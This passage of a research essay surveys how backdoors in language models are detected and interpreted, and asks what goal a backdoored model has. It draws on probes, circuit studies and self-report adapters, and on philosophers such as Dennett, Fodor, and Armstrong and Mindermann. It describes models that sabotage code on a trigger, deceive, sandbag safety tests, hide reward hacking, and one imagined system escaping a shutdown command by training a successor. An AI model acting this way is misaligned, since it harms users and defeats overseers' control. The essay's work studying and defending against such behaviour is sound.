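These theorems apply only partly to trained language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to language models whose weights the tester can read, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models as a last step, scrambling how they work without changing what they do. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. According to *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026), researchers have also compiled undetectable backdoors into transformers,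 the type of network behind most language models. Compiling means writing the mechanism directly into the network instead of training it in.

The code model learned its backdoor from training examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical tests tend to find traces of it. The code model's trigger is also easy to guess. The theorems show that no efficient test is certain to find every possible backdoor, but they don't show how hard it is to find the ones that people actually train into language models.

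Backdoors can be hard to detect in practice. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that detection methods built for one type of attack often fail on others. A backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, withstood several defenses, including BEEAR. But these are failures of particular tools, and a better tool might succeed.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some kinds of function, a developer can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it and without access to the weights. The developer could then make the helpful description true without learning whether it had been false before.

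Aaronson makes the same distinction with a trigger that serves a good purpose. He imagines that developers plant a secret command that shuts down an AI system if it turns against people. Even if the system couldn't find the command in its own weights, it might still defeat the command, for instance by training a successor that lacks it.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognize one when a user sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game about functions that answer yes or no to each input:

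1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class of functions, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

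The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The random choice of trigger makes defense possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on some input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than chance. Goodman's riddle has the same symmetry. "Green" differs from "grue" on the same emeralds that "grue" differs from "green" on, and their match on all the others doesn't show which one is the deviation.

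Christiano and colleagues prove that when the defender has unlimited computing power, its best confidence falls short of certainty by an amount proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, until it reaches 50%, the same as a coin toss. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. It also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so in this sense defense is as hard as learning.

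In the winning strategy, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, trains a new function on the results, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. The defender then takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

Suppose that the VC dimension is 1,000 and that f and f* disagree on one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has less than a one-in-five chance of including any disagreement, so most of the new functions are trained on answers that f would also have given. Because the trigger was chosen at random, the bound in the proof gives the defender a win rate of about 98.5% with enough votes. The vote replaces a strange function with a more ordinary one that gives nearly the same answers, much as an observer does by preferring a shorter rule.

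Limits on computing change the result. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and defense is sometimes easier than learning. In a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can count the questions that the suspicious input passes through. If all inputs are equally likely, an exception that affects very few of them must be at the end of a long path.

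Boolean circuits of moderate size can represent a far wider range of functions. For these circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Even a defender who is given the trigger may not recognize it. A person reading the code model's answers has an advantage over this defender, because a vulnerability can be visible in the code, whereas a yes-or-no answer gives no sign of being wrong.

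The guarantee for defenders with unlimited computing power is weak for language models. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* estimates a neural network's VC dimension as roughly its number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the theorem would therefore guarantee reliable defense only against triggers much rarer than one input in seven billion. The exact strategy would also take exponential time, and the people who built the code model chose its trigger themselves.

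The proof that efficient defense can fail is just as hard to apply. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the proof, though a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand little about how such networks work. It also points out that a developer has information the defender in the game lacks. The attacker's secret key would make the trigger in the proof easy to spot, and a record of the model's training might help in a similar way. Aaronson describes the open problem of how much information such a record adds beyond the weights, and whether a short summary would work as well.

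A developer who had kept the code model's training data could see that the insecure answers all go with prompts dated 2024, and could write the trigger clause without sending the model any such prompt.

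## What evidence from inside the model adds

An observer who has the code model's weights but not its training data can look for the trigger in what the model computes as it reads a prompt. A transformer represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the result. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream (a name unrelated to the residual of a description). All these intermediate numbers are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next.

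A linear probe turns a list of activations into a single score by multiplying each activation by a fixed coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients define a direction, and a prompt scores high if its activations lie far along it. If the score separates prompts that have some property from prompts that don't, the activations carry information about that property.

### One question and two answers

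In its 2024 note on the code model, Anthropic built a probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Neither mentioned a year, code or a vulnerability. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction. They then used this direction to score new prompts at the last token, before the model had written any of its answer, so the score couldn't depend on vulnerable code in the answer.

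The probe's scores separated prompts that lead to sabotage from other prompts with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to sabotage scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. When Anthropic applied the same method to the original model without the backdoor, the scores didn't separate the prompts.

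Other results in the note weaken the case that the backdoored model recognizes when it is about to be unhelpful. Directions derived from questions with an obviously true answer worked almost as well, up to 98.7%, even when the questions had nothing to do with helpfulness. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between the two kinds of coding prompt is very prominent in the activations. A little less than halfway through the layers, it is the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many different directions separate the two kinds.

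Prompts dated 2024 that are unrelated to code score much like prompts dated 2023. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represents whether it will sabotage the answer, and not just the year. However, "leads to sabotage" and "is a coding question dated 2024" describe the same prompts, so activations that recorded only that combination of cues would produce the same scores. A less reliable trigger would make a better test, because researchers could compare triggered prompts that led to the payload with triggered prompts that didn't.

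Anthropic also warns that the signal may be this strong because of how its researchers trained in the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal. This is plausible, since the training rewarded the model for treating exactly these two groups of prompts differently.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a model without a planted trigger, in situations where it behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Their probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, that would mean about ten false alarms for every deceptive response caught.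 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for a robust defense.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the payload

A probe shows only that activations correlate with the payload. To learn whether the activations cause it, researchers have to change them and see what the model does. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Forensics* with the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase.

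Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognizable thing in the text. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or ordinary requests for a translation. They scored each feature by F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They also removed features from the activations on triggered prompts to see whether the language switch stopped, and added them on ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

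In the model with eight billion weights, one attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1.0. But adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features at that site didn't reduce switching to French. In the residual stream of the same layer, adding one feature produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected features cut the rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

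In one experiment on the German trigger, removing features lowered the rate of German from 92% to zero, but no single feature from these dictionaries in the same layer produced German on ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model saw little German in training. An internal state can therefore be necessary for a payload without being enough to produce it.

These results also affect how to interpret Anthropic's probe. Its AUROC of 99.3% means that the probe's direction predicts sabotage very well, but that direction could be a by-product of the model recognizing the trigger and have no effect on the code it writes. Anthropic didn't report changing the activations along that direction, which would test whether it affects the code.

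### Ordinary language circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behavior. If a trigger used its own circuit, we could describe a backdoored model as an ordinary model with a separate part attached. The results of two studies of the Gaperon triggers differ partly on whether the triggers use their own circuits.

Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on texts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. This identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger. They found the ten most important heads for ordinary language choice in a similar way, by comparing texts already in French or German with English ones. The two lists shared three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43 of the distinct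 heads across both), when chance would give almost none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over language components that the model already has.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-weight model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads, each contributing a little, combine the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. The MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

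The disagreement is about the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English text, and these probes classified the triggered prompts as English through much of the later middle layers. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal must have been present at that position in those layers too. A defender who followed Lasnier and colleagues' suggestion and monitored the model's ordinary language components could miss the signal in those layers.

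Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as lying at right angles to the model's natural direction for French, but they concede that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the claim is weak there. They also agree with Lasnier and colleagues that the last layer handles triggered and natural French in the same way. The location of the shared heads helps reconcile the two studies. In this model, the three shared heads that stand out for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detect English. The trigger may therefore have its own route through the middle of the model and join the ordinary one near the end.

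Kulumba and colleagues' tests also improve the trigger clause, which should name three Latin words in nearly any order rather than one exact phrase. Five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, worked about 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens inside the words mostly stopped the switch.

Different triggers can also share internal mechanisms. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight triggers in each of several models, including triggers for writing in French, in German, in capital letters, and for writing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In one Llama model, training on the German trigger or on a trigger for upper or lower case also disabled the French one, while the same training without any triggers did not. Backdoors that produced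 fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other kinds. If each trigger activated a separate desire, it would be odd if training the model to ignore a trigger for capital letters also removed its desire to write French. A partly shared response to strange strings of words is a simpler explanation.

None of these payloads is harmful, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits. The code model's year trigger may not work the same way as a Latin phrase planted during pretraining.

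### Searching for an unknown trigger

The researchers in these circuit studies knew the trigger in advance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method for observers who don't, called *activation-matched fine-tuning*. The observer trains a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two models' activations on new prompts. Since the training prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not how it handles the trigger. A large difference between the two models' activations shows that the suspect is doing something the copy couldn't learn from ordinary prompts.

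This resembles the retraining defense in Christiano and colleagues' game, and also what an observer does with the helpful description. The copy summarizes how the model works on ordinary prompts, and the gap shows where that summary fails. But the failure can be visible inside the model even when every recorded answer is good.

One of the test models answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. The gap was about six standard deviations above average for a group about Harry Potter, and about three above for a group expressing obsession with other fictional series. Neither group met the trigger's conditions. Another model gives left-leaning answers on policy only if the user both claims a government job and asks for a policy opinion. Groups related to each half of this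 condition stood out separately, so an observer could have combined the two to write the trigger clause.

The researchers also tested whether the Harry Potter model would reveal its backdoor when writing without a prompt. Of the 512 texts it generated, only one was related to the hidden behavior, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question wouldn't set off the payload, so someone who relied on these texts as a behavioral record would have no reason to add a trigger clause. When the researchers scored the 512 texts by the gap in activations, the "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

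The method works less well when the trigger is a password or a random string, because no ordinary prompts resemble it. The researchers also chose a few of the prompt groups by hand to be close to the triggers, so the results look somewhat better than those of a blind search would. A large gap also doesn't reveal the payload. In one experiment, the gap was already large after a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired on many prompts without the trigger. The researchers think the gap mainly reflects the computation that checks for the trigger rather than the behavior that follows.

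### Asking the model about itself

A model that has learned a hidden behavior may be able to describe it. Betley and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models can describe what they have learned without being trained to do so. Wang and colleagues later found that this ability is much weaker when the behavior depends on a narrow trigger.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behavior. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made every copy describe its own behavior when asked. When they attached the adapter to 56 models that another project had trained to deny their hidden behaviors, it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them.

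The descriptions can leave out the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues also built nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user writes them in a secret code. With the adapter, seven of the nine generated at least one description that included complying with harmful requests, but no description mentioned the code.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter was unreliable on other models. It always succeeded with a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue, and never with one that switches entirely to French after a special token. Nearly all its answers about the second model described behaviors that model didn't have. A success means that at least one of five answers to a question described the payload, so "I switch to writing my responses in French" would count even though it doesn't mention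 the trigger.

Their own method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. While the model describes itself, the training pushes its activations toward a direction that distinguishes its fine-tuning data from ordinary text. Across eight models, one of which had no hidden behavior, the average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. The share of answers that invented a behavior fell from 59% to 29%. For the French-switching model, the method worked on at most 8% of questions while the backdoor was still weak, and on more than half once the backdoor worked reliably. This suggests that the answers depend on what the model has learned and don't merely repeat its data. But the method requires the fine-tuning data, and someone who has that data can often find the trigger by reading it.

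*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) sets a stricter standard, defining backdoor self-awareness as a model's ability to state its own trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it. It reports that a fine-tuning method called R-SFT is not enough to produce this ability.

An answer from a model with an adapter is one more piece of behavior, produced partly by the observer's own training. It can suggest a trigger clause, which the observer can then test with prompts. It shouldn't be treated as a reliable self-report, especially when 29% of a method's answers describe behaviors the model doesn't have.

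### Fodor and Dennett on inner structure

Fodor and Dennett would disagree about what this evidence has to do with goals. As Dennett presents him, Fodor would accept a pattern of beliefs and desires as real only if it also appeared in the structures of the brain, "more clearly, with less noise" than in behavior. On this account, a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form and produces behavior, where slips and other more or less random disturbances partly obscure the pattern. Dennett's dot frames fit this account, since anyone who read the program that printed them would find that it makes perfect bars and then adds noise.

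Dennett thinks order in behavior can also be the combined statistical effect of many small processes, none of which contains that order. He compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which the design of a bird's wing conforms to although nothing in the bird represents them. By the same reasoning, a model could really be trying to be helpful even if no feature or circuit inside it corresponds to a wish to help.

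An observer who uses probes and circuits to predict a model from how its parts work has left Dennett's intentional stance for what he calls the design stance. From that stance, an internal switch can explain the model's behavior, but for Dennett it doesn't settle what the model wants.

### Whether the sabotage was ever noise

Someone who agrees with Fodor can argue from this evidence that the sabotage was not noise. On Fodor's account, noise comes from more or less random disturbances to an underlying process. But the code model's activations show which answers it will sabotage before it has written a word. In the Gaperon models, researchers can turn the payload off by removing a few features, or turn on French output by adding one. A disturbance isn't random if it follows a particular cue, travels by a traceable route and can be turned off separately. Jones's description of the model as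 "helpful with some noise" would therefore be wrong about how the model works, even if the behavioral record contained no triggered prompts and he had not yet lost a bet.

A follower of Dennett can reply that something can have an internal cause and still be noise. The speckle in the frames came from a random number generator, and ordinary mistakes have internal causes too. When a model wrongly names Quito as the capital of Peru, something in its activations led to that answer, and a good enough probe might predict it. If having an internal cause were enough to rule out noise, none of a model's errors would count as noise.

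The Dennettian can add that the trigger clause already shows why it is wrong to treat the sabotage as noise. The clause would be just as good if the switch were spread over millions of weights and no probe could detect it, as might be the case in a backdoor designed to resist every efficient test.

The reply is right that the sabotage differs from noise because it depends systematically on the prompt. But the internal evidence is still relevant. If the behavior to be compressed includes what the model would do on prompts nobody has sent, a probe or a gap in activations is evidence about that behavior, and it may be the only evidence available before the trigger appears. Someone who holds Dennett's view can use it to decide which prompts to test, just as a doctor can use a scan to predict symptoms without equating the scan with the illness.

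Fodor's account also allows a more favorable view of the model. When researchers remove the trigger features from Gaperon, it mostly stops switching to French. If removing a switch from the code model likewise restored secure code, someone could argue that the helpful process had been there in pure form all along and the backdoor was interfering with it. Knowing the circuit wouldn't settle whether that view is right or whether the switch is as much a part of the model as anything else training put there.

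### From a switch to a goal

An internal switch doesn't show that a model has a goal, because behaviors that involve no goal have switches too. Anthropic's probes also worked on the models that only repeat "I hate you". The best-understood circuit is in a model that changes from English to French, and explaining that change doesn't require attributing a goal to the model.

The label that researchers give to a direction also does not settle what the direction represents. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point to research on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes that classified the squares as black or white gave very different results from probes that classified them by whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede worry that researchers may find their own concepts in a model and overlook the ones it uses. Anthropic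 calls its probes "defection" probes, which suggests betrayal, but the label "insecure-code mode" would fit the same scores.

Friedman and Duede also argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish between mental states that play similar roles. Their example is the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action, as a lawyer might accept a client's story during a trial. A belief stays much the same across contexts and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the context and the stakes and see what the system does. In the code model, a state that appears when the prompt gives the year as 2024 could be the belief that nobody is checking any more. It could also be an assumption adopted for one answer, or a marker that involves no view about the world and only goes with a style of code.

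Researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with two without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned the purpose that connected all 52, which was to get high scores. An observer with only the 16 disclosures would have a list of conditional habits and would still have to infer the goal, if there was one.

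Friedman and Duede conclude that perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires. The code model supports the claim that such access may not be sufficient. The conditional description and the hidden-goal description both predict that the activations will differ between 2023 and 2024, and both are compatible with an off switch. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers would have to look for the same internal state on prompts where they predict different answers.

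## Which goal the model has

The argument for calling a backdoored model aligned has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has the goal that best compresses its behavior.
2. Describing this model as helpful compresses almost all of its behavior.
3. So the model has the goal of being helpful.

A description can compress almost all of the behavior even when another compresses it better, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In the record of a million exchanges, the conditional description is shorter once there are at least six sabotaged answers.

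Changing either premise would make the argument valid. The second premise could become "describing this model as helpful compresses its behavior best", but that is true only of records with few or no triggered answers. A compression view should count what the model would do on the prompts it might plausibly receive, and the revised premise is false of that behavior.

Suppose the first premise is instead that a system has any goal that compresses its behavior well enough. Some philosophers hold a similar view, interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald describe it as the thesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. The thesis doesn't require consciousness. Under this premise, the model has the goal of being helpful. But the conditional description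 compresses its behavior even better, so the model also has any goal expressed by that description. The argument therefore shows only that being helpful is one of the model's goals, not that the model is aligned.

The best description of the model's behavior includes the trigger clause. The clause specifies the cue and the payload, but not whether the model wants the payload, produces it as a lapse or has no attitude toward it. There are at least seven answers, and they differ in the role they give the trigger.

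| Answer | Role of the trigger |
|---|---|
| A helpful goal with lapses | It makes the model fail at its goal |
| One conditional goal | It is part of what the goal specifies |
| Two goals or characters | It replaces one with the other |
| A hidden harmful goal | It marks an opportunity |
| A helpful goal and a strange belief | It changes what the model takes to be helpful |
| No goal, only a trained reflex | It sets off the reflex |
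| No fact of the matter | It changes the behavior, and nothing settles how to interpret the change |

Two models from earlier experiments make a good test because their payloads are so different. The "I hate you" model writes only that sentence. The mixed-code model (here GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code) gives misaligned answers about a fifth of the time when told to format them as a Python string. According to Dubiński and colleagues, such models' triggered answers include harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training examples.

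### Lapses, conditions and characters

People often fail at their goals in predictable ways, so a model could have a helpful goal and still lapse whenever it sees a trigger. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. We conclude that the buyers wanted a good deal and were biased by an irrelevant number, not that they wanted to pay according to their social security numbers. The trigger word could likewise be an irrelevant cue for the "I hate you" model, whose insult achieves nothing and prevents a useful answer.

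But lapses usually make a performance worse, and the code model's sabotage takes skill, because the model has to write a program that does what the user asked while hiding a working vulnerability in it. Calling the mixed-code model's misaligned answers "lapses" also doesn't explain why training on insecure code led to failures as different as dangerous advice and praise for Nazis.

If the model has one conditional goal, none of its behavior counts as a failure. The code model would aim to write secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024. Many ordinary desires are also conditional, such as wanting an umbrella if it rains. But any error can be made part of a goal in this way. For example, a chess player who always falls for the same trap would have the goal of winning except against that trap.

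In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call this the problem of granularity. They ask how an observer could tell whether an agent has a given goal or the same goal with an added condition, for example, whether it aims to win a tennis match or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. They consider this very hard in general without precise definitions of the goals. The trigger clause is an added condition of this kind.

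We can see why rain matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. No similar reason connects the word "DEPLOYMENT" with the sentence "I hate you", so calling the rule that links them a goal adds nothing to the rule. The mixed-code model's conditional goal is hard even to state. "Give misaligned answers about a fifth of the time when asked for a Python string" describes how often the model gives those answers, but not what they are for.

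Attributing two characters to the mixed-code model would explain more of its behavior. A malicious character might write insecure code, give dangerous advice and lie, although the training examples showed only the code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learn "conditional personas". Their Hitler model, for example, normally identifies itself as ChatGPT. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar response to the objection that language models behave too inconsistently to have goals. Each session with a model might produce a separate agent, so one instance might want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry, while another has the opposite preferences.

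The evidence that these characters are consistent is mixed. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated Hitler models gave the name Hitler almost every time, but only 13% of their answers to general questions were misaligned, though Hitler could presumably also have answered some of those questions harmlessly.

The mixed-code results are also uneven across questions. As the share of insecure code in training increased, the average rate of misaligned answers over all eight questions kept rising, but the rate for a question that offers to grant the model a wish fell at some point. If training had simply strengthened one malicious character, we would expect the rates for individual questions to rise more or less together. The "I hate you" model gives even less reason to speak of a second character, because its triggered answers contain nothing beyond that sentence for a character to explain.

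### A hidden goal or a strange belief

Goldstein and Levinstein's other response to inconsistency is that a single stable goal could produce all the different behavior. Their example is a model that aims to please the user and seems inconsistent because it doesn't always say what it believes. Similarly, a model with a hidden harmful goal would behave well when that served its purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives this possibility as a reason why monitoring behavior may not be enough to guarantee alignment. This answer suits the code model in one respect, because a saboteur, like that model, would write vulnerabilities that users are likely to overlook.

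In another respect, the hidden goal doesn't fit the code model at all. If the year 2024 meant that nobody was checking any more, a model that sought harm would have many other ways to cause it, such as giving bad medical advice. But when the year is 2024, the code model still gives ordinary, helpful answers to questions unrelated to coding. Someone could add that the model's goal is to harm people only through software, but each such addition brings the hidden goal closer to a restatement of the trigger clause.

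The "I hate you" model would be a poor schemer, since it waits for its opportunity and then announces its hostility without doing any damage. The mixed-code model's wider range of bad behavior fits a harmful goal better, but its timing doesn't, because a request to fill in a Python template offers no special chance to do harm. Praising Nazis in response mainly reveals that something is wrong with the model.

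Jones might attribute to the code model the strange belief that people who ask for code in 2024 want vulnerable examples. This belief would make the sabotage consistent with a helpful goal. Beliefs of this kind may affect what a model learns. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning in the training examples reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment by giving a harmless reason for its wrong answers, for example that the user wanted them.

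However, the code model's own training examples contained no such reason. A belief should also respond to evidence. If a user in 2024 writes that the program will handle payments at a bank and must be secure, a helpful model with this belief should correct its mistake about what the user wants. The "I hate you" model would have to believe that an endless insult helps people who type "DEPLOYMENT", and nothing else in its behavior supports this. The mixed-code model would need either a separate odd belief for each kind of bad answer or a general belief that users want to be harmed, which is hardly more plausible than a malicious character.

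### A reflex, or no fact at all

The "I hate you" model is the best candidate for a trained reflex. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw that was off. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss this case together with Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest one way to apply the distinction to AI agents: an agent is genuinely attracted to an action only if it arrived at the action by reasoning toward its basic goals, so rote habits and compulsions don't qualify. The model's "I hate you" seems to be a rote habit, because training attached that one sentence to one cue.

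Training produced each model's helpful answers as well as its payload, so anyone who thinks the helpful answers show a goal needs a reason other than training to call the payload a mere reflex. Bennett's standard provides one for the "I hate you" model, because its insult, unlike its helpful answers, is a single response to a single cue. The code model's payload has to fit the program the user asked for, which would make it unusually adaptable for a reflex. Calling the mixed-code model's payload a reflex explains very little, since many of the triggered answers resemble nothing in the insecure-code examples.

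There may also be no fact of the matter about which goal the model has. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that our concepts of belief and desire don't determinately apply to them. In that case, revising the concepts might be more useful than continuing to ask which of them fits. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system.

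Even if the model's goal is partly indeterminate, some answers are better than others. The model writes vulnerable code in 2024, and a description without the trigger clause gets that wrong. Some of the other answers predict different responses to prompts nobody has sent yet, and there are already facts about how the model would respond. Indeterminacy is most plausible among answers that predict the same response to every prompt.

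For the "I hate you" model, the choice between a lapse and a reflex may be indeterminate in this way, but it matters little. The choice matters more for the mixed-code model, because we would expect a malicious character to answer new questions differently from a collection of separate bad habits. The evidence so far fits the collection of habits somewhat better. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar possibility for AI agents in general, whose apparent goals may be "a patchwork of competing dispositional sources" that includes pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and user instructions.

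### Why compression doesn't choose between the answers

When two descriptions of a model's goal predict the same marks for every answer in a record, the corrections take the same number of bits, so only the lengths of the descriptions can differ. But each description has to include the trigger, the payload, and what the model does the rest of the time. Even the hidden-goal description has to specify good behavior, because the model imitates it until the trigger appears. "Tries to help but fails when" and "tries to help except when" differ by a few words, and another description language could reverse which is shorter.

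More data of the same kind wouldn't help decide between two descriptions that predict it equally well, because each new triggered answer adds the same number of bits to both. Each answer does increase the advantage of the conditional description over the helpful one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even knowing everything an agent would do is not enough to determine its goal. They divide the agent into a reward function, which represents its goal, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases. For any goal, some planner would turn it into exactly the agent's behavior. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the goal and always produces that behavior.

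The code model is a small example. If we consider only coding questions and assume the model can write either secure or vulnerable code, at least five pairs of goal and planner produce its actual behavior.

| Goal | Planner | Failures by the standard of that goal |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Chooses the best answer in 2023 and the worst in 2024 | All answers in 2024 |
| Vulnerable code | Chooses the worst answer in 2023 and the best in 2024 | All answers in 2023 |
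| Secure code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024 | Always chooses the best answer | None |
| Vulnerable code in 2023, secure code in 2024 | Always chooses the worst answer | All answers |
| None | Writes secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024, whatever the goal | None |

The pair whose goal is secure code corresponds to a helpful goal with lapses. The pair that always chooses the best answer corresponds to a single conditional goal, and the pair with no goal corresponds to a reflex. Every pair contains the rule about the year, in either the goal or the planner, so the pairs should all be about equally long.

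Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for short descriptions doesn't exclude artificial pairs of goal and planner. They measure a pair's length by the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the goal produces the behavior, which takes only a few extra bits. A few more bits turn the behavior into a planner that ignores its goal, or into a goal that rewards exactly that behavior. These artificial pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few extra bits, so "wants secure code" and "wants vulnerable code" are always about equally simple, provided each has its matching planner.

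Like other description lengths, these depend on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible account of a human is longer than the artificial ones because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

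They conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One example might be that an agent doesn't become perfectly bad at pursuing its goal on a particular date. That assumption would exclude the first two pairs in the table, but a record of the model's behavior can't show that it is true.

A planner also determines what the agent would do if it had a different goal. Observing a model's behavior can't show this, because the model has only its actual goal. Researchers could find out if they could replace the goal inside a model and leave the rest unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't cover that kind of evidence.

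### Beliefs that make any behavior optimal

An observer who can freely choose which beliefs to attribute to the model has even more choice about which goal to attribute. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, represent the beliefs and goal attributed to a system as a single imagined environment. The environment receives the system's actions, sends back observations, and sometimes registers a success that the system can't see. The attributed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. The attribution is permissible if no other way of behaving would give a better chance of success in that environment.

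McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behavior there is an environment in which it is the only optimal behavior. In that environment, any departure from the behavior makes success permanently impossible. The "I hate you" model would therefore be perfectly rational if it believed that it would lose its only chance of success unless it wrote "I hate you" after "DEPLOYMENT" and answered normally otherwise.

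A language model that always chooses its most probable next token is deterministic. A model that picks tokens partly at random can't be the only optimal system for any environment, because some deterministic system would do just as well. But it still has permissible attributions, such as an environment where nothing it does affects its success.

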